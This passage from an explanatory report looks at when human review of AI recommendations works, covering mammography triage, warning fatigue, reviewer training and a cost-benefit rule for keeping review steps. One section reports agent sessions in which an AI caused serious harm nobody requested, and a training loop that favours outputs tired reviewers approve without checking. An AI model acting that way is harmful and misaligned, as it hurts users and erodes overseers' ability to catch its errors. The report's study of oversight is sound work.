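The 7% of women with the top score had 85% of the cancers that screening found. Radiologists therefore found cancer in one of every 14 women in this group, compared with about one in 200 under standard reading. Concentrating the cancers this way should reduce radiologists' tendency to miss rare targets. Lång and colleagues wanted the scores to lead radiologists to look harder at high-risk images and recall fewer healthy women from the low-risk group.

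In the interim results, routing cut the number of readings by 44.3%, from 83,231 to 46,345. *Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reports a 44.2% reduction in the full trial of about 106,000 women.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues published the final results in The Lancet in January 2026, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. Screening detected 80.5% of cancers with AI support and 73.8% without it, with the same specificity in both groups. Over two years, doctors diagnosed 1.55 cancers per 1,000 women between screenings in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* gives the counts as 82 and 93. This difference was not statistically significant, and the confidence interval ran from 35% fewer such cancers to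 18% more. The upper end was within the 20% increase that the researchers had set as their limit.

This is strong evidence for the whole procedure, but the trial can't separate the effect of routing from that of the marks. It also doesn't show whether radiologists' attention changed as they gained experience with the software, and Lång and colleagues warn that people may come to rely on it too much. Radiologists at one centre read all the images, and 14 of the 16 had more than five years' experience in breast imaging. Sánchez points out that the trial did not measure breast cancer deaths or overdiagnosis, the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm.

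The researchers didn't time the readings. At their assumed speed of 50 an hour, the interim reduction would save about 740 hours, which a hospital would have to weigh against the price of the software.

#### Keeping the routing accurate

An update to the model can change who gets a second reader. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compared two versions of mammography software. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening found, up from 87.1% with the older one. Both versions gave it to only about 45% of the cancers that doctors diagnosed between screenings, so under the Swedish procedure more than half of the women with those cancers would have had a single reader.

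New sites can cause similar problems. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* reports that when Google's mammography system was installed at 12 sites as a trial, its thresholds needed adjusting because the data there differed from the data used to set them.

An office that uses risk scores to decide how closely to review each case should keep sending a random sample of low-risk cases for full, blinded review. Otherwise, it would find errors only in cases with high risk scores. It should also recheck the score thresholds after each model update.

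### Warnings that change in appearance

When repetition has weakened people's response to a warning, changing its appearance can slow the decline. The best evidence comes from the three-week phone experiment mentioned earlier, in which 102 students installed and ranked apps on their own phones and saw about five permission warnings each weekday. Some warnings listed a risky permission, such as charging purchases to the user's credit card, and the students were told to reject those apps.

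Both groups rejected 87% of the risky apps at the start. After three weeks, students who always saw the same warning design rejected 55%, while those whose warnings varied among 16 designs rejected 76%. Varying the design therefore prevented about two-thirds of the decline.

Ignoring a warning had no bad consequences in the experiment, so students may have learned that the warnings didn't matter. But this was true for both groups, so it doesn't easily explain the difference between them. The analysis covered only risky apps, and it doesn't show whether the changing designs also made students reject more safe ones or whether the benefit lasts beyond three weeks.

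The office could vary how a caution about irregular earnings looks to a claims officer, but keep the documents and buttons in the same place, because moving them would slow him down. Designing and testing the versions takes time, and a more noticeable caution helps only if it prompts him to check the payslip.

### Feedback and training

Most reviewers never hear about the errors they accept. Telling them can help them spot similar ones and remind them that errors still occur.

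The most relevant field evidence comes from the Penda clinics, where the reduction in treatment errors grew from 4% to 13% after managers began coaching clinicians. Increasing experience may also have helped, and the study followed the tool's use for only about three months.

In the letter-search experiments, feedback on planted targets also helped people detect the kind that was rarely planted, but only within a short session. The benefits office should therefore give feedback on several kinds of error.

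Feedback on missed errors alone could make officers override too readily. Each set of examples should also include false overrides and sound recommendations that looked suspicious. The blinded second review already supplies these cases, so the main extra work for officers is discussing them. Half an hour a month for 20 officers would total 120 hours a year.

General training in AI isn't enough, since wrong advice still misled the doctors in Pakistan after 20 hours of it. Showing people actual failures may work better. In a 2008 laboratory experiment by Bahner, Hüper and Manzey, 24 people used an automated aid to diagnose faults in a simulated industrial process. Those who had seen the aid fail during training checked its advice more thoroughly. The experiment was small and didn't follow people through months of work.

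An office can use its model's real mistakes for this training, including some that the model supported with persuasive reasoning. It needs to replace the examples when the model changes, or officers will keep looking for errors that no longer occur.

### Rest, rotation and work without the model

Breaks help with fatigue and, for a while, with habituation. In the phone experiment, the odds of rejecting a risky app were about 2.2 times as high after at least a day without warnings, though this was only just significant in a one-sided test. Students' response still declined over the three weeks despite a night's rest between sessions and weekends off, so breaks alone are unlikely to be enough.

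Limiting the workload may have a more lasting effect if checking has weakened because of the number of prompts. In one study, primary care clinicians accepted fewer reminders when a visit produced more of them, but the study didn't test a limit. If a limit raises the time for each review from six minutes to ten, an office with 5,000 claims a quarter needs 333 more hours of review time each quarter.

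*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* recommends enforced breaks, shifts, and rotation between tasks or between assisted and unassisted versions of the same task, but reports no measurements of their effects. Frequent rotation also gives officers less chance to learn where the model fails.

Regular work without the model is meant to keep people from losing the skill they need to judge its recommendations. The evidence that people lose this skill is mixed. Polish doctors found adenomas in a smaller share of unaided colonoscopies after their centres introduced AI, but a Norwegian trial found no lasting decline. Neither study tested whether regular unaided work protects skill, or how much of it people need.

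The measurement plan already has officers decide a small share of claims alone, so the office can start with those. If an unaided decision takes 30 minutes and a review takes ten, having officers decide 5% of 5,000 claims alone adds about 83 hours of work a quarter. Claimants could be harmed if officers make more mistakes without the model, so the office should compare the officer's answer with the model's before sending a refusal.

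Practice won't help reviewers who lack the knowledge to judge the case. In the experiment with long answers, people who researched each answer did no better than they would have by accepting every one. An office with such reviewers needs a specialist or a different way to check the model, since paying the same reviewers to spend longer would probably waste money.

### Automating routine approvals or supporting the reviewer

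Some developers think organisations should automate routine approvals and keep people for rare, consequential cases. Their best evidence is Anthropic's experiment with dangerous commands, in which people blocked 13.6% and an automated check blocked 89%. The check missed 116 commands, and people blocked only six of those. The value of a second check depends on the errors that the first one misses:

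combined catch rate = first check's catch rate + share it misses × second check's catch rate on those misses

Adding the testers' decisions to the automated check would have raised the catch rate only from 89.0% to 89.6%. The testers caught six of the 116 harmful commands that the check missed. They would have caught about 16 if their mistakes had been unrelated to the check's. Both seem to have missed some of the same commands, perhaps because some harmful commands resemble ordinary ones.

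Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety system had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with automated review. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment because users weren't randomly assigned to the two modes and a model graded the harm.

Companies already divide the work this way. Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production* describes a prototype at the self-driving technology company Nuro that automatically approved the routine 90% of actions and sent sensitive ones to a person. Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode* lists automated review as the usual starting mode for Claude Code, though some actions still require a person's approval.

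Margaret Mitchell, Avijit Ghosh and Samir Passi take the opposing view in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, arguing that people catch few errors because the task companies give them erodes the skills it requires. As an automated system does more, its operator gets less practice and is less prepared for the rare case that needs a person. Keeping people only for emergencies could therefore mean that they make the most serious decisions with little recent practice.

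Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi also describe a feedback loop in which tired reviewers approve fluent summaries without checking them, developers treat the approvals as a sign of success, and training then favours summaries that are easy to approve. To break the loop, they want developers and employers to treat reviewers' needs as seriously as the system's capabilities. Their proposals include letting people review related actions together, choosing reviewers who have the right expertise and don't benefit from approval, and dropping targets that reward speed.

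One objection is that people will adapt to AI agents as they did to search engines. The paper replies that a search engine returns results for a person to assess, while an agent takes actions the person has to authorise as they happen. Another objection is that better explanations will solve the problem. The paper agrees that they can help, but points out that a reviewer needs attention and expertise to use them.

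Their case lacks evidence that the full set of measures works. Support for reviewers would have to be very effective to close a gap as large as the one in Anthropic's experiment. Measuring reviewers more closely also has risks, as the authors acknowledge, because employers could use the data for surveillance or turn the metrics into targets.

Accountability complicates the choice. A claimant who loses an allowance needs someone who can explain the decision and change it, and an automated check can't answer to a tribunal. But a person who approves hundreds of recommendations without time to read them offers little accountability either, and may take the blame for decisions they had no practical chance to correct.

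The two sides agree on more than their conclusions suggest. Anthropic still recommends human review of high-stakes changes to live systems, and Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi accept automated checks for properties that don't require judgement. They disagree about whether people can stay competent at rare cases once they no longer handle routine ones. That probably depends on how the organisation uses the time it saves. Reviewers have a chance to keep their skills if they spend some of that time working unaided and practising with known failures, but the risk of losing those skills is much more serious if the organisation only cuts staff.

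An automated check that blocks most errors before a person sees them makes the remaining errors rarer and harder to spot. But if the check sends suspicious cases to a person, as in the Swedish trial, errors become more common among the cases that person reviews. An office should test the person and the automated check on the same planted errors and measure how many each catches that the other misses.

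### Keep, redesign or remove

The final decision depends on whether the step prevents enough harm to justify its cost:

net benefit = *p* × *c* × harm of a missed error − (1 − *p*) × *f* × harm of a false override − cost of review

Suppose three offices have the results that Ana, Cleo and Ben had after six months. Reviewing 10,000 claims at 5.2 minutes each takes 867 hours. One unit of harm is again the harm of one false override. If correcting one takes the equivalent of half an hour's work, the review time equals 1,733 units of harm.

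| | Harm prevented | Cost of review | Net benefit | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana's office | 4,153 | 1,733 | 2,420 | Keep |
| Cleo's office | 2,563 | 1,733 | 830 | Redesign, because harm has risen since the start |
| Ben's office | 1,180 | 1,733 | −553 | Redesign with a deadline, or remove |

Before applying the rule, the office should check what the law requires. If a person must have real influence over the decision, the office can't replace the review with automatic approval. It has to make the review work or stop using the model for that decision.

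1. **Keep** the step if the net benefit is positive even at the cautious end of its confidence interval, harm hasn't risen beyond the margin set in advance, and no tested alternative does better at a similar cost.
2. **Redesign** it if it fails any of these conditions but reviewers can still judge the cases and the measurements point to a remedy. Change one thing for a random half of reviewers, and compare the two halves with the same pool of planted errors and matched correct cases. Set a deadline, such as six months, and test again near the end, because a new display may help only while it is new. In the meantime, send the most harmful decisions for a second check.
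3. **Remove** it if the redesign fails, or if reviewers can't tell wrong recommendations from right ones. Let the model act alone only if its remaining errors are acceptable. Otherwise use a tested automated check, have a qualified person decide without the model, or withdraw the model.

If the results are too uncertain to support a decision, the office should collect more data and protect the riskiest cases in the meantime. After removing a confirmation step, it should still run blinded reviews of a random sample, and it should set in advance the error rate at which human review resumes. It should also keep enough people in practice to review cases.
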